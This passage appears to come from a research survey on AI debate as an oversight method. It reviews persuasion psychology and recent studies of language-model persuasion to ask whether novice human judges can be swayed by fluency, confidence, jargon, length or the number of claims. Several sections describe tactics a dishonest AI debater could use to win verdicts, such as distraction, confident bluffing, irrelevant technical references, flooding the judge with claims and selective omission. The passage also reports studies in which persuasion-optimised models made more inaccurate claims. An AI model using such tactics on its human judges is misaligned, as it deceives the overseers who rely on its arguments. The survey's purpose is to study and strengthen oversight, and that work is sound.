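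The pattern also appeared when Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes*, used a magazine advertisement for a fictitious product. According to Simply Psychology, readers who expected to choose such a product soon were swayed by the quality of the claims, while the other readers went mainly by whether the endorser was a celebrity.

### How researchers choose strong and weak arguments

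In these experiments, researchers define argument quality by people's responses in a pretest. They show people a pool of arguments for the proposal and record the thoughts each one provokes. Arguments that provoke mostly favourable thoughts go into the strong message, and those that provoke mostly counterarguments go into the weak one. Petty and colleagues also checked that the two messages seemed equally easy to follow, so that they would differ in how convincing they were and not in how hard they were to read.

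This procedure measures how persuasive an argument is to people who think about it, not whether it is true or valid. A made-up statistic about rising test scores could pass the pretest as easily as a real one if the readers couldn't check it. The story about the author's friend would count as weak even if it were true. An argument can do well because it is sound, or because these particular readers don't notice its flaw.

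The choice of pretest readers therefore makes a large difference. Suppose researchers pretest Bob's claim that Lemma 23.8 follows trivially from Theorem 14.2. Algebraists might list several objections, so the claim would count as weak. But undergraduates who have never met a functor might think that it sounds precise and that Bob seems to know the field, so it would count as strong. The ELM's prediction that argument quality will decide a careful judge's verdict is thus a prediction that she will agree with careful readers like her. If she is a novice, those readers are novices too, and they could share her mistakes.

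The definition also builds in part of the result, since it isn't surprising that arguments chosen because they please people who think about them also persuade people who think about them. The definition doesn't guarantee the other finding, that students with little at stake were less sensitive to the difference between strong and weak arguments and went by the source instead.

Another difficulty is that the strong message contained statistics and the weak one contained anecdotes. A student who believed that numbers are better evidence than stories could have told the messages apart without working out what the numbers implied. Petty and colleagues found a similar problem in Chaiken's design. The low-relevance students responded less to this difference, so noticing it probably took some attention. But we can't tell from the experiment whether the attentive students reasoned about the evidence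 or applied a rule about what good evidence looks like. A debater could learn to satisfy such a rule, for instance by putting a figure in every reply.

### Experiments that reduce understanding

Relevance mainly affects motivation. Petty and colleagues point out that it could also affect ability, because people have often thought more about issues that concern them and so can evaluate new arguments more easily. But their two groups of students were equally knowledgeable about exams, so the researchers attribute their result mostly to motivation. Other experiments vary ability, which an untrained debate judge lacks.

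In 1976, Petty, Wells and Brock varied people's ability to process a message by distracting them as they listened. Macmillan's *The Effects of Distraction on Persuasion* summarises one of their experiments, in which the message proposed a cut in tuition. Mildly distracted listeners agreed with the proposal more when its arguments were strong than when they were weak. Highly distracted listeners agreed about equally either way.

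Distraction therefore hurts a speaker with strong arguments and helps one with weak arguments. Jargon had a similar effect in the earlier numerical illustration, lowering the novice's accuracy even though both debaters used it. A debater with the weaker case can therefore gain from using dense notation or raising many side issues.

Petty and colleagues describe another experiment from 1981, in which rhetorical questions led people with little at stake to think more about a message but disrupted the thinking of people who had a lot at stake. If this carries over to debate, rhetorical questions would distract judges who were already concentrating.

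A distracted listener differs from a novice because she lacks attention rather than knowledge. In later experiments with distracted participants, extra time to think about the message restored the influence of argument strength. A novice would probably gain less from extra time, unless a debater had explained the terms.

*Comprehension's Role in Persuasion* (Ratneshwar and Chaiken, 1991) comes closest to the situation of a novice judge. Participants read about a new product whose inventor was either an expert or a novice. One study varied how long people could look at the description, and another varied how much background knowledge they had for making sense of it. When people understood little, they based their attitudes to the product on the inventor's expertise, which made no difference when they understood more.

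This fairly directly supports the claim that cues matter more when a judge can't follow the argument. The study of background knowledge is especially useful because it varied something that expertise provides, unlike relevance or distraction. The participants also chose a reasonable cue, since an expert's invention is probably more likely to work.

In a pilot study, Ratneshwar and Chaiken found that people who couldn't understand a message blamed the source and therefore thought worse of the message. Not understanding a message can thus lower people's opinion of the speaker, whereas in the main studies it led them to rely on the speaker's reputation.

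Which of these happens in a debate may depend on whom the judge blames for her confusion. A judge who knows she has no training in algebra can blame her own ignorance, and may defer to the debater who sounds more expert. But if Alice's turn is clear and Bob's isn't, she has a reason to blame Bob. Blaming the less clear debater would reward clarity, which is what the designers want as long as the true answer is no harder to explain than the false one. When the true answer is harder to explain, it would penalise the honest debater.

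### Careful readers and ambiguous arguments

*Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (Chaiken and Maheswaran, 1994) showed that a cue can influence people even when they are thinking hard, whereas in the experiments on relevance, cues seem to influence people only when they aren't thinking. Participants read a strong, weak or ambiguous message from a source of high or low credibility. The task seemed important to some participants and unimportant to others.

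When the task seemed unimportant, the source alone determined people's attitudes, whatever the message was like. When it seemed important, the outcome depended on the message:

- If the message was clear and contradicted what the source's credibility would suggest, only the content of the message mattered. An example is a credible source with plainly weak arguments.
- If the message was clear and agreed with what the source's credibility would suggest, the content and the source each had a separate influence.
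- If the message was ambiguous, both had an influence, and part of the source's influence came through people's thinking about the message. People who believed that it came from a credible source had more favourable thoughts about it.

These results match the attenuation, additivity and bias that the heuristic-systematic model (HSM) predicts. Of the three, bias is most likely to affect a novice judge.

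Suppose Bob writes that a left adjoint is unique up to isomorphism, which is clear to a mathematician. A judge who doesn't know the phrase "up to isomorphism" reads the sentence carefully but has to guess what the phrase adds. She may take it as a sign of precision if Bob has struck her as the more competent debater, or as hedging if he has struck her as evasive.

Biased reading seems to describe a conscientious judge better than simple inattention does. Researchers who hire judges can detect inattention to some extent, because inattentive people answer quickly and fail simple checks. A biased reader passes the checks and gives relevant reasons, and more pay wouldn't give her the knowledge she needs to resolve the ambiguity.

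A cue can affect a judge's verdict directly or by changing how she reads the arguments, and the difference matters little for her accuracy. Both effects would appear as a larger weight b on the cue in the earlier numerical illustration. But they need different remedies. If the judge uses a debater's reputation as a substitute for reading, a designer can make her read. If the reputation changes what she finds in the text, the designer has to hide it until she has finished reading, or make the text less ambiguous. Credentials are easy to hide, but a debater's tone is harder because it is in the same sentences as the arguments.

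*Persuasion and Pragmatics*, a study of source credibility, describes a related hypothesis, the guru effect, under which a credible source can change people's attitudes by influencing how they interpret unclear material. If that is right, an obscure sentence would harm a trusted debater less than a distrusted one.

There are reasons to be cautious about applying the 1994 result to debate judges. Researchers infer bias in people's thinking from the thoughts they report, but a person who has already formed an impression may report thoughts that justify it. The source also had some influence that didn't depend on people's thoughts. Ignorance could also protect a judge from another kind of bias. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, argues that people with a personal stake in an issue will process a message without much bias only when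 they know little about the topic. Its two experiments found some support for this. So a novice may be less inclined than a specialist to defend an existing opinion, but more open to suggestion from the debaters.

### How well the main result replicates

The original experiments were small, and psychologists have since found that many small experiments overstated their effects. The most thorough check on this research concerns need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, which serves as a measure of the motivation people bring with them. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris reported in 1983 that students with a high need for cognition distinguished strong from weak arguments about comprehensive exams much more sharply than students with a low one.

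*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the test with 2,365 students at 20 institutions in the United States and Canada. It examined ten effects, including this one, mainly to test whether the time of the semester affects psychology experiments. The students read strong or weak arguments for the exam, answered five questions about the arguments' quality, and completed a short need-for-cognition questionnaire.

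In the replication, students rated the strong arguments higher, but need for cognition had no detectable effect on the size of the difference. The researchers measured each effect by partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that the effect accounts for once the other effects are set aside. In the 1983 study, argument quality accounted for 59% and its interaction with need for cognition for 17%. In the replication, the figures were 3.3% and about 0.005%, and the 95% confidence interval for the interaction went up to only 0.2%.

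The smaller effect of argument quality matters as much as the missing interaction. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, a student who read the strong arguments would give a higher rating than one who read the weak arguments about 96% of the time in 1983, and about 60% of the time in the replication. The experimenters chose these arguments so that one set would be clearly better. Two AI debaters both trained to persuade will probably produce arguments that differ less in quality.

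Ebersole and colleagues considered several explanations for why they didn't find the interaction. Their six-question version of the need-for-cognition scale was less reliable than the original 34-question one (0.67 against 0.87, where 1 means no measurement error). By a standard correction, this would shrink the interaction by about a quarter, far too little to reduce 17% to nearly nothing. The 1983 experiment had invited only people from the top and bottom thirds of the scale, which makes a difference between groups easier to see. But when Ebersole and colleagues analysed only their own top and bottom thirds, the interaction still didn't appear.

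Another possibility was that the strong and weak arguments differed too little to produce an interaction. If so, sites where argument quality had a larger effect should have shown a larger interaction. They tended to show a smaller one, although 20 sites can't establish this with much certainty. The setting may also have mattered, because the students did a series of unrelated tasks in about half an hour, and even people who enjoy thinking may not have thought much about any one of them.

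Petty and Cacioppo responded in 2016 with a list of possible limitations, and Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested some of them in 2017. They found the interaction with a revised procedure but not with the Many Labs procedure. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) repeated that comparison at nine locations with 1,219 participants. Ebersole's team again found the interaction with the revised procedure, with f² = 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.056). That is a partial eta squared of about 2.4%, about a seventh of the 1983 figure. Luttrell's team had reported a much larger interaction, outside the confidence interval.

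| Experiment | Participants | Effect of argument quality | Interaction with need for cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cacioppo, Petty and Morris, 1983 | about 114 | 59% | 17% |
| Ebersole and colleagues, 2016 | 2,365 | 3.3% | 0.005% |
| Ebersole and colleagues, 2017, revised procedure | 1,219 across both procedures | not in the abstract | 2.4% |

The follow-up did not confirm that the revised procedure was better than the old one. The difference between them was in the expected direction but could have been due to chance (p = 0.135). However, the 2016 interval for the interaction lies entirely below the 2017 interval, which suggests that the procedure makes some difference. Ebersole and colleagues recommend the revised procedure, with large samples, for future research.

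People who enjoy thinking are probably slightly more sensitive to argument quality, but only under favourable experimental conditions. Choosing debate judges by how much they enjoy thinking would therefore probably improve their verdicts very little. Need for cognition is also a measure of motivation, and the replications didn't test whether distraction or poor understanding makes people rely on cues. Nor did they vary the source. The experiments most relevant to a novice judge have not been through this kind of replication.

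*Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of many experiments on involvement, and Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis does the same for tests of the ELM's predictions about argument quality. Combining studies gives a more precise average, but if the published studies overstate an effect, their average does too. The large replications therefore deserve more weight in estimating the size of these effects.

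### From opinions about exams to verdicts about facts

The students in the exam experiments were experts in one respect: they had all taken exams and knew what it would mean to face another one before graduating. When the topic mattered to them, they could use this knowledge to evaluate the arguments. The judge of an AI debate about an unfamiliar proof has no such knowledge, so we can't simply assume that relevance would make her weigh the arguments as the students did. The replications used the same topic, and the students in them had an average age of 19.

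Whether seniors should take an exam is also a matter of opinion, so nobody could mark the students' attitudes right or wrong. If the question had been factual, such as whether the exams raise test scores, students who went by the source would have trusted a national commission over a high school class, which is sensible. Students who weighed the arguments would have relied on eight claims that experimenters had picked for their effect on readers.

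Suppose the commission is right 80% of the time on such questions, and a close reading of the arguments gives the right answer 65% of the time. A group that goes by the arguments in 70% of cases and by the source in the rest would be right about 70% of the time. A group that goes by the arguments in only 20% of cases would be right 77% of the time. The second group thinks less about the arguments but does better, because the commission is right more often than a close reading is. Attitude experiments can measure how much weight people put on arguments and cues, but not which of the two more often leads to the right answer.

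Judges must choose one side, but attitudes vary by degree, so the effect of an attitude shift on verdicts depends on how divided the judges already are. In the low-relevance condition, the source shifted attitudes by 0.7 standard deviations. If judges were evenly divided, a shift of that size would raise support for one side from 50% to 76%. If only 7% favoured that side at first, it would raise support to about 21%. Cues should therefore decide the most verdicts when the arguments leave judges undecided, which is likely to be common among novices.

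Finally, the participants heard only one side. Nobody pointed out to the Missouri students that a story about the author's friend is little evidence about exams in general, or asked where the figures on test scores came from. An opponent who did so could make weak arguments fail even with inattentive listeners, because understanding a short objection takes less effort than thinking of it. But an opponent could also make a strong argument look weak with a plausible but wrong objection. When an argument is ambiguous, an opponent can offer the judge another reading. For example, Alice could explain what "up to isomorphism" means and say which step would fail if Bob were using it as an evasion. The readers in the 1994 experiment had only their impression of the source to help them interpret an ambiguous message.

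## Experiments on fluency, confidence, jargon and length

Most of the attitude experiments used the source of the message as the cue, which can't help a judge choose between two debaters that are copies of the same model. One debater may still be easier to read, sound more confident, use more technical terms or make more points than the other. Psychologists have studied each of these features, mostly with short texts that people read without hearing a reply. Their experiments test in which direction each feature shifts readers' judgments, and some compare readers who know the subject with readers who don't.

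### Fluency

Familiar statements are easier to read than new ones, and they are also more often true. Ease of reading is therefore some reason to believe a statement, but it misleads when it has another cause. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", in coloured print on a white screen. Blue and red statements were easy to see, while green, yellow and light blue ones were harder. The students judged the easily visible statements true more often than chance, and the others true at about chance level.

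The colour of the print has no bearing on geography, so the students must have responded to how easy the text was to read, or to something that came with it. But the effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. A shift of that size would raise the chance that an evenly torn judge gives a favourable verdict from 50% to about 55%. Repeating a statement has a larger effect, about 0.49 standard deviations in a meta-analysis of 70 studies.

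Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the right answer. This is probably because people sometimes judge a statement by how it feels without consulting what they know. An expert judge who reads quickly could make the same mistake.

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted that they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. He then tested whether this works. He took excerpts from six personal statements for graduate study in English and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in a word processor's thesaurus. Readers decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, which together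 gave a score from −7 to 7. The original excerpts averaged 0.67, versions with a third as many replacements averaged −0.17, and the fully altered versions averaged −2.1.

Replacing words by rule can make an essay worse as well as harder to read, so Oppenheimer ran two further tests. In one, students read the same paragraph of Descartes in a plainer or a more complex translation, and half of them knew who had written it. In the other, he replaced the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with short ones. If clumsy replacement had caused the first result, it should have hurt the simplified abstract too, but readers thought the simplified version's author was more intelligent.

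| Text | Simpler version | More complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Descartes, with his name | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Descartes, anonymous | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Sociology abstract | 4.80 | 4.26 |

The numbers are ratings of the author's intelligence out of 7. Descartes's name raised the ratings about twice as much as the plainer translation did. The evidence for the effect of wording is also weaker than it first appears, because the main comparisons in the three experiments have two-sided p-values of about 0.09, 0.06 and 0.05. In the first experiment, however, the correlation between complexity and rejection is significant at the 5% level. The best argument for the effect is that all three experiments found differences in the same direction.

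Like Reber and Schwarz, Oppenheimer found that people preferred the text that was easier to read. But in Oppenheimer's last experiment, readers could see that the difficulty had a cause unrelated to the author, and they overcorrected for it and favoured the harder text. A judge who blames her own lack of training for an unreadable turn might overcorrect in the debater's favour in the same way.

Schwarz, in *Metacognitive Experiences in Consumer Judgment and Decision Making*, explains such reversals by people's naive theories of their own minds. People draw different conclusions from a feeling of ease depending on what they think causes it. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) showed that people can learn new theories. Participants who learned to associate ease with falsehood began to distrust statements that were easy to process. They learned this more readily when the ease came from colour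 contrast than when it came from repetition, and the distrust they learned from colour contrast didn't carry over to repeated statements.

This limits how much training can help judges. A judge warned that polished writing is sometimes false might still believe claims that a debater has made familiar by repeating them. Teaching judges to distrust clarity in general would also be a mistake, because a debater who explains the disputed step well is also easier to read. Designers could instead give both transcripts the same layout and have a separate model cut repetition, which would remove much of the fluency unrelated to explanation.

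### Confidence

People who know a subject usually speak about it more confidently than people who don't, so listeners take confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, call this the confidence heuristic. Their participants compared two hypothetical financial advisers who estimated the probability that various stocks would rise. One gave more extreme probabilities than his accuracy justified. Participants tended to prefer him to the more moderate adviser and thought he knew more.

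Listeners' preference for confident speakers can reverse when they learn that a speaker was wrong. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) asked people to evaluate witnesses who made an error in their testimony. The error damaged a witness's credibility more if he had been confident about it, and a less confident witness could then seem more credible than a more confident one. The researchers concluded that people judge a speaker's calibration, meaning how well his confidence matches his accuracy.

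These two results are compatible because Tenney's participants learned about a mistake. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, varied whether people could see how accurate advisers had been. When people could, confident but inaccurate advisers received low credibility ratings. When this information was missing or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested people were in buying the record that would have shown his accuracy.

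Some arithmetic shows why an error does so much damage. Suppose a listener thinks a confident speaker is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 95% of the time, or a bluffer, who is right 60% of the time. If she learns that he was wrong once, the chance that he is an expert drops from 50% to 11%, because an expert errs 5% of the time and a bluffer 40%. If she learns that he was right, the chance rises only to 61%. He would need five correct answers to make up for one error. But if she never learns whether he was right, her estimate doesn't change, and he loses nothing by bluffing.

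The judge of an AI debate about an unsettled question usually doesn't find out afterwards whether the arguments she heard were sound. If confidence wins her verdict, training will reward confidence however often the confident debater is wrong. Designers can penalise debaters for confident errors on questions whose answers the designers know, but this may not make the debaters better calibrated on other questions.

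An opponent can also supply feedback within the debate. If Bob says with complete confidence that Definition 17.6 covers infinite sets, and Alice quotes the definition to show that it doesn't, the judge can see that Bob was confidently wrong without understanding the lemma. Judges who behave like Tenney's participants will then trust Bob less on points they can't check. This is useful if debaters who make small errors also tend to make large ones. But an honest debater can misremember a definition too, and a dishonest opponent would have good reason to dwell on the mistake. The judge should therefore consider whether the disputed step depends on it.

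The confidence experiments varied what people knew about the speaker but not their knowledge of the subject, so they don't show whether confidence impresses experts less than novices. The ELM predicts that it does, provided the experts have the time and motivation to read the arguments.

### Jargon

Technical terms may impress a reader because experts use them, or because they make an explanation seem complete. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) tested this with good and bad explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which merely restates the finding. Some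 readers received versions that also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, and experts confirmed that this neuroscience was irrelevant to the logic of the explanations.

Readers rated how satisfying each explanation was from −3 to 3. The average ratings from adults with no training were as follows:

| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With irrelevant neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.86 | 0.90 |
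| Bad | −0.73 | 0.16 |

Adding neuroscience barely changed the ratings of good explanations, but it raised those of bad ones by nearly 0.9 points and cut the gap between good and bad by more than half. This is worrying for debate because it helps the side with the worse explanation. Without the neuroscience, even readers with no training could tell that a circular explanation was poor.

Students in a neuroscience course were also more satisfied by explanations with irrelevant neuroscience. The experts were not, and they rated good explanations lower when irrelevant neuroscience was included. Expertise therefore removes the effect, but a single course may not be enough, so a short tutorial or glossary may not protect debate judges either.

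Eriksson (2012) found a similar pattern with mathematics in *The Nonsense Math Effect*. He recruited 200 people with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. Each read two real abstracts, one from evolutionary anthropology and one from sociology, and judged the quality of the research. Eriksson had added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one of the abstracts, with an equation that made no sense there. Readers tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher, except those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

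The people who resisted the equation were not experts in anthropology or sociology. Presumably they were used to equations and either saw that this one had no connection with the text or weren't impressed by it. To resist jargon, a judge might therefore need only enough familiarity with that kind of jargon to ask what it contributes, rather than full expertise. However, Eriksson didn't assign people to their degrees, so readers with scientific training may have differed from the others in other ways.

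In the 2008 experiment, adding neuroscience made the explanations longer as well as more technical. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) tested the effects of length and neuroscience separately. Readers were more satisfied with longer explanations and with explanations that contained neuroscience, and the two effects were independent. The researchers also asked people to choose between a good explanation and a bad one, which is close to what a debate judge does. People generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. In a third study, a plain reference to the brain worked as well as technical vocabulary, which suggests that readers were responding to the kind of reason given and that difficult words weren't necessary.

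That last result helps reconcile these studies with Oppenheimer's. His long synonyms made the text harder to read without adding anything that looked like a reason, whereas a mention of the frontal lobe adds an apparent cause and hardly makes the sentence more difficult. If this is right, a debater gains little by calling a proof "efficacious", and more by citing a named theorem irrelevant to the disputed step. Liu and colleagues tested jargon in AI debates together with other rhetorical devices, so we can't tell from their result which ones the judges responded to.

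The direct comparison by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins is also relevant to whether an opponent protects the judge. The harm came when only the bad explanation mentioned the brain, so an opponent could have cancelled the cue by mentioning the brain too. Pointing out that the bad explanation was circular would have helped more, because readers could have checked this without knowing any neuroscience.

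### Length and the number of arguments

A long message may persuade because it seems better supported. In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, Petty and Cacioppo (1984) gave students three or nine arguments for a comprehensive exam, a topic they had used in other experiments. The arguments were all strong or all weak, and the exam either could affect the students or would come too late to do so. Students with nothing at stake were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Students with something at stake were more persuaded by nine strong arguments than by three strong ones, but less persuaded by nine weak arguments than by three weak ones.

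There is also a contrary finding on length: adding weak arguments can make a case less persuasive, because a reader who thinks about each argument finds more to object to. Padding therefore helps a debater when the judge goes by the number of arguments and hurts when she thinks about each one. To find out whether length sways a judge, designers have to add weak points to one side and see whether her verdict moves towards or away from it, not just check whether she favours the longer side.

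Petty and Cacioppo varied motivation, but *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) compared people by their knowledge, measured by how readily they could recall their own beliefs and experiences about protecting the environment. People who could recall little were more persuaded by a longer message on the subject than by a shorter one. People who could recall a lot were more sensitive to whether its arguments were strong or weak. These two groups resemble novice and expert judges, and the results match the ELM's predictions.

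Recalling beliefs and experiences is not the same as knowing a subject, though. A person may recall many things about the environment because she cares about it, so motivation could explain part of the difference. The experiment also doesn't show how much someone has to know before length stops mattering.

A word limit doesn't equalise the number of arguments, and the 1984 experiment suggests that this number influences inattentive readers. A designer who wanted equal numbers would have to limit each turn to one claim.

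### Arguments written by language models

A language model can add facts and figures to either side of a question in seconds, which no participant in the older experiments could do. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured the effect on people's opinions. They had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss a political issue with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a given position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers instructed the models to use various strategies, such as storytelling, appeals to moral values, and facts and evidence.

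Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions the most, by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as they could. Across strategies, opinions shifted about 0.3 points more for each additional checkable claim the model made. Appeals to moral values did worse than the simple instruction.

The instruction to use facts also made the claims less accurate. The table gives the share of claims that an automated fact-checker rated as accurate. The ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84).

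| Model | Other instructions | Instruction to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 82% | 72% |

The most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training produced about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. So a participant in the most persuasive conditions read about 6.6 inaccurate claims, compared with 0.9 for the average participant.

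Selection for persuasiveness had a similar effect. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose the best of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. With open-source models, this raised the opinion shift by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The reward was predicted belief change, much as debate training would use predicted human verdicts, but no opponent challenged the false claims. Training against verdicts raises further problems, such as models learning to be verbose.

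Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once they controlled for the total number of claims. A model they told to fabricate information was also no more persuasive than the same model without that instruction, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the simplest reading is that models pushed to make many claims make more false ones, and that readers accept true and false claims alike.

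### Why more claims persuade

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether the number of claims explains why models persuade better than people. They compared models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several groups of people. One group was 56 elite competitive debaters, who had prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. The models shifted opinions on British policy questions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words in less than a second.

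The researchers then limited a model to messages about as long as the debaters' and sent at about the same speed. The number of checkable claims dropped from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the model did no better than debaters who had practised against it (difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). People also rated the restricted model's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

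Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in opinion shift, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. This comparison uses only 13 averages, and the groups differed in other ways, such as who was writing. The experiment that restricted the AI model is better evidence because it randomly assigned people to longer or shorter messages, though it changed length, speed and number of claims together. When the researchers put the number of words and the number of claims in one statistical model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion.

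People could hardly tell when claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (r = 0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The models' persuasive advantage over humans was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

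A confident tone didn't account for the advantage. The models used fewer words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" than the people did, though they also hedged less, and the advantage remained after adjustment for both. Appeals to authority may backfire. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) rated how much each message by GPT-5 relied on logic, emotion and authority, and found that messages with more appeals to authority were associated with less belief change. That analysis had only 32 participants and the result was barely significant, but the association was in the same direction in 750 earlier debates. Neither dataset showed a clear association between logic and belief change.

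Making more claims could persuade people in at least three ways, which the Hackenburg experiments don't separate. Each claim might add a little weight, more claims might make it likelier that a person meets the one that convinces her, or she might take the number itself as a sign that the case is strong. Only the third is a cue in the ELM's sense. The ELM holds that attitudes based on cues should fade sooner, which allows an indirect test. When the researchers asked people again five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The models kept at least as large a share of their effect as the humans did. If the number of claims had worked as a cue, we might have expected the models' effect to fade faster.

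### When an argument's appearance becomes the cue

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) apply the usual contrast between arguments (the central route) and cues (the peripheral route) to language models. They simulated 6,000 conversations in which five models gave a simulated user advice or information on everyday questions from Reddit, then labelled the persuasive techniques in the models' turns. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of these turns but in only 22.6% of popular human replies to the same posts. The humans relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony. When the researchers told the models to persuade, logical appeals rose to 77.4% of turns, and the models nearly stopped inviting the user to reflect.

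Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that human persuasion leans towards the peripheral route and that models concentrate on the central one. But the route depends on what the reader does with a text, and the researchers labelled only what the text contained. The users were simulated, and the study did not measure whether a person changed their mind. A paragraph with premises, statistics and the word "therefore" persuades by the central route if readers check whether the premises are true and support the conclusion, but by the peripheral route if they see the statistics and the "therefore" and assume the writer must have a good case.

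Text that looks like an argument can itself be a cue, as the irrelevant neuroscience, the meaningless equation and the nine weak arguments were. A novice judge is especially susceptible to such cues. Telling her to ignore tone and credentials wouldn't help, because the cue is in the part of the text she is supposed to read.

It is hard to tell from a judge's verdicts whether she took the central or the peripheral route. In Petty and Cacioppo's test, a cue helps strong and weak arguments equally. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so by that test the number of claims looks like a cue. But a careful judge who cannot look anything up would also respond equally to a true statistic and a false one. She would think about what each implies, and her only mistake would be believing the false one.

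A better test would add claims that are true but irrelevant to the conclusion. A novice who reads carefully can often notice irrelevance without knowing the subject, just as readers noticed the circular explanations when no neuroscience was present. If irrelevant claims persuaded her as much as relevant ones, she would be counting claims. If they persuaded her less, she would be paying attention to what the claims said, and her main problem would be that she cannot check facts. Designers could then help her by letting her look up sources, which would do little for a judge who counts claims.

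A speaker who makes only true claims can still mislead a careful judge by leaving others out. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some of their effects. Two particular facts would lead the target to the persuader's favourite, but all the facts together would lead it to a different proposal. When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, and the persuader had to discover what it knew and wanted, OpenAI's model o3 did no better than chance. When the targets were people, o3 did better than human persuaders, and the difference was significant when o3 could see what the targets knew and wanted. The researchers suggest that rhetoric explains o3's success with people.

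An opponent is well placed to correct such omissions because he gains by revealing them, but correcting a large number of claims is harder. The restricted model in the 2026 experiment wrote about 350 words per conversation and made about 12 checkable claims, or one for every 29 words. At that rate, a debater with three turns of 100 words could make about ten claims. If each claim takes 60 words to rebut, an opponent with the same 300 words could answer only five and would have none left for his own case. A judge who counts unanswered claims would then favour the side that made more claims.

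The opponent doesn't have to answer every claim if the conclusion depends on each one. In the primes example, Alice's total is wrong if either of her two half-range counts is wrong, so Bob needs to attack only one. Ten separate reasons to believe a policy will reduce crime don't depend on each other. If Bob refutes one, nine are left, and the judge has to decide whether the false claim was an isolated slip or a sign that the others are false too. The conclusion of a mathematical proof usually depends on every step, while arguments about policy, history or medicine often rest on separate reasons.

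## Mock trials with disagreeing experts

In most of the experiments described so far, people read or heard only one side of a question. Jurors in a civil trial often hear two experts contradict each other about a technical fact that the jurors have no training to settle, and the jury's verdict binds the parties. This makes the jury the closest human precedent for the judge of an AI debate.

In recent lawsuits over the weed killer Roundup, plaintiffs say that the product gave them non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer, and scientists testify on both sides. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) reports that some juries have found for the plaintiff and others for the manufacturer, and that one of the judges thought there was credible scientific evidence on both sides. Such disputes are common. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) cites a survey of 529 civil trials. Experts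 testified in 86% of the trials, and 57% of the trials had opposing experts from the same general field.

A real verdict rarely shows whether the jury was right or what persuaded it. Psychologists therefore run mock trials, in which volunteers act as jurors in an invented case and researchers vary one or two features of the testimony at a time.

### The PCB trial of 1996

Cooper and colleagues, psychologists at Princeton, wanted to know what jurors do when they can't follow an expert. They assumed that jurors are motivated to reach a fair verdict, so difficult testimony would limit only their ability to weigh the arguments. A judge of an AI debate who tries hard but lacks expertise is in the same position.

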